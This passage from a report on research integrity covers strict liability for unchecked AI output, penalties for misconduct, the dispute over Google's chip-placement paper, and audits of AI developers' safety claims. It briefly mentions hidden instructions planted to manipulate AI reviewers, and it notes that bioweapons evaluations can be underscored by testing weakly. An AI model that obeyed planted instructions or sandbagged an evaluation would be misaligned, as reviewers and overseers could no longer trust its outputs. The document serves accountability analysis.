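Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson acknowledged that tools for detecting AI output take a lot of work to test and install, and that they soon stop working well as AI models improve and authors adapt.

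### Strict liability for unchecked AI output

Several venues' rules for authors now come close to strict liability, under which people are responsible for an outcome regardless of what they knew or intended.

| Venue | Conduct | Penalty | Must the author have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Invented citations | Rejection or loss of published status | No |
| ICML | Fraudulent or knowingly inaccurate statements, including fabricated data | Rejection and possible sanctions on individuals | Usually |
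| ICML | Hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI reviewers | Possible rejection of all the author's submissions | No |
| ICLR | A substantial falsehood that an AI tool produced | Possible rejection | No |
| ACL | Citations to non-existent work | Rejection, even after acceptance | No |
| arXiv | Clear evidence that authors didn't check AI output | One-year ban | No, but someone must have failed to check |

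US federal rules require proof that a person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Standards can vary even within one conference's rules. ICLR bases its policy on an ethics code under which researchers "must not deliberately make false or misleading claims". But ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* treats a substantial falsehood from an AI tool as the authors' own ethics violation, so an author who carelessly trusted a chatbot's bibliography could be in violation without having deliberately deceived anyone.

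Conferences have good practical reasons not to ask about intent. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and its organisers could not have interviewed authors about every suspicious paper. Authors can check a reference in minutes, and accepting ignorance as an excuse would most protect those who are least careful. A rejection also harms authors much less than a misconduct finding, since they can fix the paper and submit it elsewhere.

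These arguments are weaker when the penalty falls on a person. arXiv usually holds co-authors jointly responsible, so the same one-year ban could apply to both the researcher whom the Danish board found grossly negligent over invented references and the grant applicants the board cleared.

Penalties should also depend on the number of false references. Topaz argues that editors should not treat a paper with one unverifiable reference like a paper with five or more. In the audit, 27 papers had at least five, and they accounted for more than a third of all fabricated references. A venue could ask for a correction in the first case and reject the paper in the second, without having to determine anyone's intent.

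Strict liability is fair for deciding what happens to a paper, but banning an author should require evidence that that particular author was at least negligent, and the author should have a chance to answer it. NeurIPS lets people accused of plagiarism or collusion respond, but makes the organisers' decision final because time is short. But ICLR offered appeals over invented references on a similar schedule.

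ICML keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards and may give it to other conferences, journals and organisations that ask. An employer who sees a name on it could easily mistake this for a finding of misconduct, even though the conference never established what the person knew. The list should at least state the violation and whether the organisers made any finding about intent.

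### Penalties on individual researchers

Conferences can reject papers and ban people, but only employers, funders and courts can impose heavier penalties. These range from supervision to prison.

Supervision lets a researcher keep working while someone else checks the results. In 2015 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that Anil Potti, a former cancer researcher at Duke University, had falsified data, including by altering data sets to make computer models look better at predicting patients' response to treatment. Potti neither admitted nor denied misconduct, but agreed to five years of supervision for any research funded by the Public Health Service. A comparable condition for someone who altered a benchmark log would be to have a colleague run the tests and keep the original outputs.

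Funding bans vary widely in length. Retraction Watch reported in May 2026 that ORI had announced a 15-year debarment of a former Rice University scientist. NSF imposed a ban of only three years for the misconduct in nine proposals. A ban can end the career of an academic who depends on grants, but it has little effect on someone who moves to a company that pays for its own AI research.

Universities decide whether to dismiss researchers. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure, whereas the University of Melbourne kept Xia on despite a finding of misconduct. Dismissal protects the university's laboratory but not necessarily the next employer, who may not learn of it. MIT, for example, did not disclose the outcome of its disciplinary case.

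Authors can be made to repay money that their misconduct cost a funder. Retraction Watch reported in May 2026 that a court had ordered a historian to repay a grant over a "pattern of plagiarism" in books. The amount a funder can recover depends on the size of the grant, not on the harm to readers, so the author of a cheaply produced false result could mislead a whole field and repay very little.

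Researchers rarely go to prison for misconduct. Dong-Pyou Han, a scientist at Iowa State University, added human antibodies to rabbit blood to make an experimental HIV vaccine seem to work. He first accepted a three-year federal funding ban. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI whistleblower bill, complained that this was too lenient, and prosecutors then charged Han with making false statements. In 2015 a court sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $7.2 million. Prosecutors could charge Han because his false statements concerned federally funded research, and they usually could not bring such a case over a false score in a privately funded conference paper.

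### Consistency, later careers and deterrence

Han's punishment rose from a three-year ban to almost five years in prison for the same conduct. According to an article that Retraction Watch recommended in 2026, sanctions for misconduct range from nothing to prison and are applied unevenly. The cases support this, but they can't show how uneven the whole system is, because the offences differ and the most severe punishments attract the most attention.

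Secrecy makes it difficult to compare universities' penalties properly. RealClearInvestigations' *Fraud Hunters* (2025) reports that universities typically reveal nothing about their cases, partly for fear of defamation suits, even though federal rules allow them to disclose findings of misconduct. It also criticises ORI and other agencies for not publishing yearly totals of allegations, investigations and findings. ORI's annual report for 2025 now gives some totals, but not the penalties that universities imposed. Publishing the type of offence and the penalty, without names, would let outsiders judge whether universities treat similar cases alike.

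The publication output of people censured by ORI fell by a median of about 92 percent, according to *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014). This figure doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of publicity, or from the loss of output that had depended on faking data. It is also weak evidence about people whom a university punished in private.

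Evidence on deterrence is weaker still. People are less likely to cheat if they expect to get caught, and for most kinds of research fraud they probably don't. RealClearInvestigations estimates that about 1 to 2 percent of papers are fraudulent. If journals retract at most 0.22 percent of papers, and two-thirds of retractions involve misconduct, they retract no more than about one fraudulent paper in seven. The fraud estimate is rough, but it would have to be several times too high for most fraudulent papers to be retracted.

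ICML's experience suggests that a rule can fail to deter people even when they have explicitly agreed to it and detection is likely. Its method of catching AI-written reviews was public for almost the entire review period, yet it still caught 506 reviewers, many of whom had probably not heard of it. The conference can't count the reviewers who did hear of it and then followed the rule, or who just hid their violations more carefully.

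It is too early to judge arXiv's ban. The Columbia audit ended in March 2026, two months before Dietterich's announcement, so the rise it found in fake references can't show whether the ban works. Repeating the audit could give some evidence, but a fall in fake references might also come from better AI tools or from authors running the same checking software as the organisers. A repeat audit also wouldn't show whether people had stopped altering their results.

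Because few offenders get caught, requiring logs and checking a random sample of papers would probably deter more fraud than longer funding bans. The logs would also help honest authors prove that their numbers were real.

### Public criticism and lost reputation

Much of the pressure on researchers to be honest comes from colleagues. A researcher whose results nobody trusts will find it harder to get collaborators, citations and jobs. Public criticism can also work far faster than a formal investigation. For example, outsiders took only days to expose that Llama 4's leaderboard score came from a different version of the model than the one Meta released.

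Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, measured part of the damage a retraction does to an author's reputation. Citations to the author's other papers fell by about 10 percent compared with those of similar scientists. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for lesser-known ones if the retraction involved misconduct, but not if it involved an honest mistake. So colleagues seem to distinguish between error and fraud, at least when the retraction notice makes clear which occurred.

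Milder warnings may have no such effect. A study that Retraction Watch reported in May 2026 found that warnings on published papers don't change how often other researchers cite the papers. If that is right, an expression of concern at week 12 helps a careful reader who looks the paper up, but won't stop most people from building on it. To do that, journals and databases would need to alert authors who are about to cite the paper.

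Critics also depend on journals to publish what they find. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), researchers who study tropical agriculture describe trying to correct two papers. One journal declined their request for a retraction and was still reviewing their rebuttal nearly a year later. *Nature* published their correction to a study of rubber plantations almost two years after the original, which other papers had by then cited 98 times. The researchers say both papers kept influencing readers during the disputes. This is their own account, and the journals may have had good scientific reasons to disagree.

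Criticism has less force when the person who made the false claim is hard to identify. A large AI company may publish a score under its own name or list hundreds of contributors, so outsiders don't know whose reputation should suffer. Insiders may also fail to distinguish the people responsible from their colleagues. If Yann LeCun's account is right, Meta's response to the Llama 4 results probably also hurt people who had nothing to do with the scores.

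## A company's disputed result: Google's chip-design paper

Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether an AI method from Google lays out computer chips better than older methods. The dispute has involved an internal review, a lawsuit, a journal investigation and several replication attempts. Nobody outside Google has been able to rerun the main experiment.

### What the paper claimed and what Google withheld

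A chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and up to millions of tiny ones called standard cells. Engineers usually place the macros first, and the macros' positions affect the chip's wire length, power use and speed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a program to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from the score for each attempt.

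The program puts macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler algorithm then positions clusters of standard cells, and the system scores the layout on estimated wire length, component density and wire congestion. This score is a proxy for power, speed and final wire length, which engineers can't measure until commercial software has finished the layout.

The researchers reported that their method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. Their main results came from five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). They also compared the method with RePlAce, an academic placement program, and with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing starts with a layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck on one that no single change would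 improve.

Google did not release the TPU blocks. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, points out that Google's paper also didn't give the number or sizes of the macros in each block, or say how skilled the human designers were and how long they had worked. Google published code in January 2022, seven months after the paper, but left out the annealing program it had used as a baseline. It supplied two functions, including the one that calculates the score, only as compiled files that people can run but not read. Google had a commercial reason to keep the blocks private, because chip designs are valuable trade secrets, but that doesn't explain why it left out the annealing code.

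### The challenge inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google whose team evaluated whether the company could sell the method. He gives his account in Chatterjee (2023), *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, a sworn court filing that contains allegations rather than findings.

Chatterjee alleges that Google's comparison with two commercial tools on 20 chip blocks was unfair. More than a third of one tool's runs failed to finish, and the researchers counted these as losses for the tool. They ran both tools on default settings but customised their own method for each block. Google's method came first on 13 of the 20 blocks, but those wins came from eight different variants. Picking the best variant for each block inflates a method's results, much as picking the best of many models inflates a leaderboard score.

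Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, give a very different account of what seems to be the same comparison. They report that in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties. Both accounts could be accurate, because blind ranking stops the judges from favouring a method but can't correct for unequal tuning.

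Chatterjee's team also tested annealing and reported in October 2020 that it reliably beat reinforcement learning. A follow-up in March 2021, meant to reconcile the two teams, found that the two methods scored similarly on most blocks and that annealing did better on crowded ones. Chatterjee says that a member of the other team reproduced these results, and that Google had submitted the paper to *Nature* without mentioning his team's data.

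Chatterjee told managers that the claims could amount to fraud, partly because a chip-software company was discussing a $120 million cloud deal with Google and might be misled. One senior colleague replied that he saw excited researchers who had perhaps hyped early results, but no cheating. In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning also lowered his performance rating and pay. Goldie and colleagues quote a court declaration in which a Google investigator said Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. Chatterjee denies saying so.

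After *Nature* published the paper, Chatterjee and others wrote up their own results in *Stronger Baselines*. They reported that RePlAce produced 26 percent better wire length than Google's method with about one hundred-thousandth of the computation. In their tests, six hours of annealing also beat six hours of training with Google's method, even when that method had already trained for 48 hours on the same set of blocks.

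A Google committee refused to let them publish the draft. Goldie and colleagues say the committee concluded that the experiments did not support the draft's claims. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that got much better results from reinforcement learning than the draft reported, and beat its annealing baseline. If their account is right, Google had a good scientific reason to hold the draft back.

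Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company. Google dismissed him in March 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023).

### The limits of Google's investigation of itself

Unlike any outsider, the committee had access to the TPU blocks and to everyone involved. But Chatterjee alleges that its chair reported up to Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division and was an author of the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues, who include Dean, call the committee independent. Its members may have judged the draft fairly, but a university would normally avoid asking people to rule on criticism of their own boss's work.

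The committee's remit was a bigger problem than its membership. It had to decide whether the critics could publish, and its chair told Chatterjee that it would not look into the conduct of the *Nature* authors and that he should take that complaint to Employee Relations, which had issued his warning. By his account, staff there had never asked about the substance of his fraud concerns and weren't trained to judge the science. So although the critics' draft got a special review, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the published paper was accurate. Chatterjee also alleges that the paper was submitted without Google's usual internal review.

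Google funded its own research, so it did not have to follow the federal procedure for universities or report to a federal office. The public knows what the committee concluded largely because its chair filed a declaration in Chatterjee's lawsuit.

### The lawsuit

Chatterjee sued in May 2022, and his amended complaint alleges whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. In July 2023 a California judge, Frederick Chung, tentatively refused to dismiss these claims. According to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), Chung reasoned that Chatterjee had adequately supported the claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an unlawful act.

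At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not address whether the paper was wrong. That question might have remained open even after a trial, because California's whistleblower law also protects employees whose concerns were reasonable but mistaken.

### The first replication and Markov's critique

Outside researchers at the University of California San Diego tried to replicate the method. They posted their first results in February 2023 and later expanded them into a peer-reviewed journal article, accepted in December 2025. In both versions of the study (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*), they ran Google's published code on three open-source designs. Andrew Kahng is not neutral, since he helped develop RePlAce. But he had also written the commentary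 that *Nature* printed alongside Google's paper, in which he urged others to replicate the work. He later retracted the commentary.

In the 2023 version, annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence outperformed Google's code. Markov, who reports more than 20 years of experience in chip layout (Markov 2023), then combined these results with those in *Stronger Baselines* and argued that two separate groups had reached the same conclusion. On 17 public circuits from 2004, for example, Google's method did about 20 percent worse on estimated wire length. He also accused the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking and misreporting, and suspected that their training data overlapped with their test data.

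Goldie and colleagues found that Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without saying so, which seriously weakens this argument. They add that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. His agreement with *Stronger Baselines* is therefore little extra evidence, and the case against Google's paper depends mainly on the San Diego results. His suspicion about the training data is also unconfirmed, because nobody outside Google can compare the training blocks with the test blocks.

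### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego group had not tested their method at all, because it had left out pre-training. The *Nature* team had trained its program for 48 hours on 20 practice blocks so it could apply what it learned to new ones. The San Diego group trained the program from scratch on every design. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. On Ariane, a public processor design, they had found that a program starting from scratch needed 48 hours to come close to the results a pre-trained one reached in six.

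The group had also used much less computing power, with 26 processes gathering experience instead of the *Nature* team's 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. In all four cases with published training curves, the group had stopped training before the program finished learning. Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, but the TPU blocks used technology below 7 nanometres, where wires get congested in different ways. The group had not shared the files needed to repeat its main results, despite more than ten requests.

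Their other main argument was that Google uses the method in real chips. They list 10 layouts produced by the method in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus seven in a general-purpose processor. They say the method's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended it for its own chips. Markov had suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, arguing that Google cares far more about a chip project worth billions than about a paper.

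Google's use of the layouts in production chips is good evidence that they work and that its engineers trust them. But it doesn't show that simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks, because Google has not published that comparison.

The critics also answered the objection about pre-training. Google wrote in its January 2022 instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. It didn't release a pre-trained model until 2024, so the San Diego group could hardly have used one before then.

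### The replication after Google's reply

Cheng and colleagues designed the 2025 version of the San Diego study to meet these objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, raised the number of processes gathering experience from 26 to 256, trained for twice the recommended time and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept eight graphics processors, citing a recommendation in an earlier paper from Google.

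The most direct test used a 7-nanometre version of Ariane with 133 macros, the only TPU-era design that Google has made public. The goal was to minimise W + 0.5D + 0.5C, where W is estimated wire length, D is density and C is congestion.

| Method | Score (lower is better) | Estimated wire length (mm) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own published run | 0.787 | Not given | Not given |
| Google's method, from scratch | 0.772 | 958 | 38 |
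| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.761 | 939 | 55 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 804 | 11 |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 952 | 0.03 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.946 | 745 | 0.02 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 931 | Not given |

The group got a better score from Google's method than Google had published, so it was probably running the code correctly. Which method wins depends on the measure. On the score, Google's method easily beats the human, RePlAce and the commercial tool, and loses to annealing by only about 1 percent. But only Google's method and annealing directly minimise that score. On wire length, Google's pre-trained model loses to annealing by 14 percent and to the commercial tool by 21 percent.

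A 1 percent gap between two single runs could be chance. On another 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the group ran Google's method nine times and annealing ten times. The average scores were 0.949 and 0.926 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 0.010 for each method, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. However, the nine runs of Google's method did not use pre-training.

Across three designs in three manufacturing technologies, annealing scored best in six of the nine cases. Google's method scored best in the other three, all on the largest design. Results on timing were more mixed, and Google's pre-trained model often beat annealing. Human experts beat the pre-trained model on the final chip measures in five of six cases involving the two larger designs, and spent less than 12 hours on each.

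The study also supports Google on two points. First, pre-training helped on a design with 532 macros, where the program failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained model, though it made little difference to speed on the small designs. Second, Google's code uses component positions from commercial software in a preparatory step, which Markov had treated as a serious undisclosed advantage because the 2023 study found that it improved some measures by 7 to 10 percent. In the new version, Cheng and colleagues found no such benefit, and neither had Goldie and colleagues.

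Doubts remain about whether the score predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of layouts by score matched their ranking once finished, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The figure was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation. Goldie and colleagues, replying to similar figures in 2023, said that weak correlations are common in machine learning. That is true, but with a correlation this weak, neither side can infer a faster chip from a better score.

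The evidence from public designs now favours the critics, because well-tuned annealing usually matches or beats Google's method on them with far less computation. This weakens any claim that the method outperforms older ones in general, but it doesn't show what happened on the five TPU blocks in the paper. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the TPU results by outsiders.

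### Nature's review

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, named the method AlphaChip and released the pre-trained model.

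Goldie and colleagues write that *Nature* found entirely in their favour. They quote a private letter of April 2024 in which a senior editor told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". This is strong support from people who had examined the paper twice, but it doesn't publicly explain how the reviewers weighed the competing experiments. The reviewers also could not have considered the San Diego group's tests of the pre-trained model, which came later.

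Markov objected that the addendum reported results on another private TPU block without describing the block, and that Google had released the trained model without its training data. *Nature*'s policy requires authors to make data and code promptly available, so the journal could have insisted on more disclosure.

The review was slow for both sides. It took about twice the 25 weeks that the US National Academies later recommended, and the warning stayed on the paper for five months after the editor's letter.

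### What each channel could compel and what it settled

| Channel | What it could compel | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal review | Access to all designs, logs and staff | Whether the critics could publish their draft |
| Peer review before publication | Data and code, as a condition of acceptance | That the paper could appear |
| Outside replication | Nothing | How the released code performs on public designs |
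| *Nature*'s investigation | Answers from the authors, under threat of retraction | That the paper stands, with an addendum |
| The court | Documents and sworn testimony | That Chatterjee's claims could go ahead in 2023 |

Replication did the most to answer the scientific question, but the researchers doing it had no power to demand material from Google. They had to wait for Google to release each piece, which is partly why a fair test of the pre-trained method appeared more than four years after the paper. *Nature*'s best chance to prevent this delay was before publication. According to Markov, it accepted the paper on condition that the authors release their code and data, and one reviewer asked for tests on the public circuits that the *Stronger Baselines* group later used. Once *Nature* had published without them, the authors had much less reason to provide them quickly.

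A dispute over a result does not by itself show misconduct. Neither *Nature* nor Google found that the authors had committed misconduct, and they deny it. If their annealing baseline was weak, they may have tuned it badly or thought it was good enough. An investigator would need evidence of their state of mind to call it falsification. The same caution applies to the critics, because Google's committee rejecting the *Stronger Baselines* draft for lack of support is not evidence that its authors were dishonest.

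One experiment could settle most of the scientific dispute. Neutral engineers could sign a confidentiality agreement and run annealing, a commercial tool and Google's method on the five original TPU blocks, spending equal effort on tuning each method. Only Google can provide the blocks, and no outside body has the authority to investigate the result and require Google to provide them. Cost is not the obstacle, since at the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, annealing one of their mid-sized designs cost about $36 and running Google's pre-trained method on it cost about $2,100.

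## Checking a developer's published safety claims

AI developers hold much of the evidence for their safety claims, as Google does for its chip-design results. Outsiders can test some of what a system card reports, but checking the rest requires access to unreleased models, logs and staff, which developers mostly grant on their own terms.

### How an internal safety review runs

A developer starts with a list of severe harms that its models might make easier, such as a biological attack. For each harm it sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would need extra protection. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces the later steps in the frameworks of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer tests the model, designs safeguards, reviews the results internally and discloses some of them in a document such as a system card.

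Developers can test what a model could do if its safeguards failed by using a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave one to a panel of specialists before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how useful the model's guidance was, to help OpenAI judge whether the model could bring a motivated novice closer to success.

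If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, closer monitoring of users or tighter security for the model's weights. The developer then tests these safeguards and estimates the remaining risk, and someone with authority decides whether to release the model. The system card summarises the tests and the reasoning, but often omits details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

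A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark but a low one on a bioweapons test. It can get the low score without altering any data, by making few attempts or testing without the tools a real attacker would use. Reporting the best of many runs misleads readers of a leaderboard, but it is the right approach when testing for a dangerous capability, because an attacker can also try many times.

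Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. If a threshold has no number, the developer can decide after seeing the results whether the model has exceeded it. Without a named decision-maker, nobody can check whether the right person approved the release.

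### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a system card with it. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in 2023, and that critics said it also broke a pledge from an international summit in 2024. Google's policy, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), was to publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due once the 2.5 series was generally available. This explains the delay, but people were using the model in the meantime. Google published a first report within weeks, which critics found short on detail. By July the model card had 17 pages, with half a page on tests by outsiders.

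In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". That is reasonable if an earlier card covers a more capable model with similar safeguards, but it lets the company decide which of its models need a card.

The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that OpenAI's "Pro" models have lacked their own safety cards since at least o3-pro. The authors concede that a Pro model is probably an existing model that uses more computing power for each answer. They argue that it still needs its own assessment because the extra computing makes it meaningfully more capable in dangerous areas, and because OpenAI charges much more for it and lists it separately. OpenAI could answer this by showing that the Pro version doesn't cross any threshold that the ordinary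 version stays below.

These disputes were about voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. A missing report may therefore now lead to a fine. It is much harder to tell whether a published report is accurate than to notice that one is missing.

### Checking a single claim

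Suppose a developer claims in a system card that its model's safeguards prevent the model from helping people build biological weapons, and cites as evidence that the model refused 98 percent of test requests.

The checker first has to establish what the claim covers, including the model version, the filters that were switched on, the languages tested and who wrote the requests. If the company claims to have followed its own framework, the checker also has to establish which version applied on the day of the release. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

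Outsiders may be unable to check much of the evidence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, reports that some headline results depended on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test questions leaking into training data.

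The checker can write new requests and send them to the public model. If the true refusal rate is 98 percent, the model should answer about four of 200 comparable requests. The chance of it answering 15 or more is less than one in 10,000. Such a result would show that the published rate doesn't hold for the new requests, but, as with a rerun benchmark, it wouldn't show that anyone falsified the rate.

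The last step is to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Even if the 98 percent refusal rate is accurate, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^50), if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the developer may ban the user after the first few. But the refusal rate alone doesn't show that the safeguards prevent misuse. The developer would also need to show how quickly it catches persistent users and how useful the occasional answer would be.

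A true finding about one part of a company can also mislead people about the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. A company might protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters.

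### Four levels of assurance

Since audits differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Black-box access means auditors can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access they can also inspect its internal workings, and grey-box access is in between.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
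|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Auditors can find glaring problems but take most company statements on trust | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Auditors can find negligence and cherry-picked results but may miss sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
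| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data and any relevant staff, decision or process | Auditors can find most concealment but may miss extremely elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Auditors can rule out deliberate deception, except by completely new methods | Several million dollars a year |

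The researchers stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted the independent evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first examples. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits. Their scheme is still useful to sceptics because it specifies what an audit at each level cannot detect.

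If a tester had changed a refusal rate from 90 to 98 percent, auditors at AAL-1 could rerun the test and notice the gap, but they would probably have to accept the company's explanation for it. At AAL-2, they would reproduce a sample of the company's tests and could compare the results with the logs. If several employees had worked together to replace the logs, it might take an AAL-3 audit to detect the change.

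### How many claims to check

Auditors with limited time can check only some of the claims in a long system card. Suppose a card makes 40 claims, K of them false, and auditors check n claims chosen at random. If every check of a false claim exposes it, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − C(40 − K, n) / C(40, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two false claims and ten checks, the probability is 1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 44 percent.

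| False claims among the 40 | 10 checked | 20 checked | 31 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | Over 99% |

Sampling therefore works well for detecting a careless company that gets many things wrong, but poorly for finding a single important lie. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of two false claims, auditors have to check 31 of the 40, so sampling saves them little work.

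Real checks also miss some false claims. If each check exposes a false claim only half the time, checking 20 claims has a 44 percent chance of finding at least one of the two false ones, no better than ten perfect checks. This calculation holds only if the auditors choose the sample and keep it secret. A developer that chose the claims, or knew them in advance, could leave out the false ones or repair them.

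Claims also differ in importance, so auditors could always check the ten that matter most to the release decision and draw ten more at random from the other 30. If both false claims were among those 30, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 76 to 56 percent. That is usually acceptable, because an error about bioweapons safeguards matters more than one about supported languages.

### Payment, access and editorial control

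Outsiders already test models under several arrangements. OpenAI offers to pay all the assessors it commissions, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline payment. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most obvious incentive to flatter OpenAI, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset the company. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't rely on developers' fees, but they need developers' cooperation because companies have taken part in pre-release testing voluntarily.

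Most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI gave its assessors early versions of GPT-5, and some assessors also got versions with fewer safeguards or the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A few companies have given government institutes similar access, along with internal documents. The institutes' tests have found problems that developers fixed before release, which is good evidence that outside testing can tell a company things it doesn't already know.

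Developers often control what the public learns from these tests. OpenAI's contracts require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has let several assessors publish detailed reports. But it could also block an unwelcome finding without readers knowing. Some of the UK institute's findings appear in the developer's own system card.

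METR negotiated better terms for a review of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of other non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

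The companies could still redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave without any public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A company that expected to look bad could therefore withdraw, which is a problem similar to that of unreported leaderboard runs. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Because METR is open about these limits, readers can take them into account.

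### What makes an auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues argue that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and should not depend on it for much of their revenue. Other industries set the limit for a single client at 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. An AI audit firm may find it hard to stay within such a limit unless it also has other kinds of client, because there are so few frontier developers.

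They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on auditors selling consultancy to the companies they audit. These rules could exclude many of the best-qualified people, because experts in frontier AI often hold shares in the companies that employed them. The researchers would let such people work on narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests, but not lead an audit.

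These measures don't stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes. Financial auditing has long had this weakness, and the failures at Enron and Wirecard showed how much harm it can do when auditors depend on a few large clients. Paying auditors from an industry-wide fund would help, but a developer that still chose its own auditor could pick a lenient one.

### The case for mandatory audits

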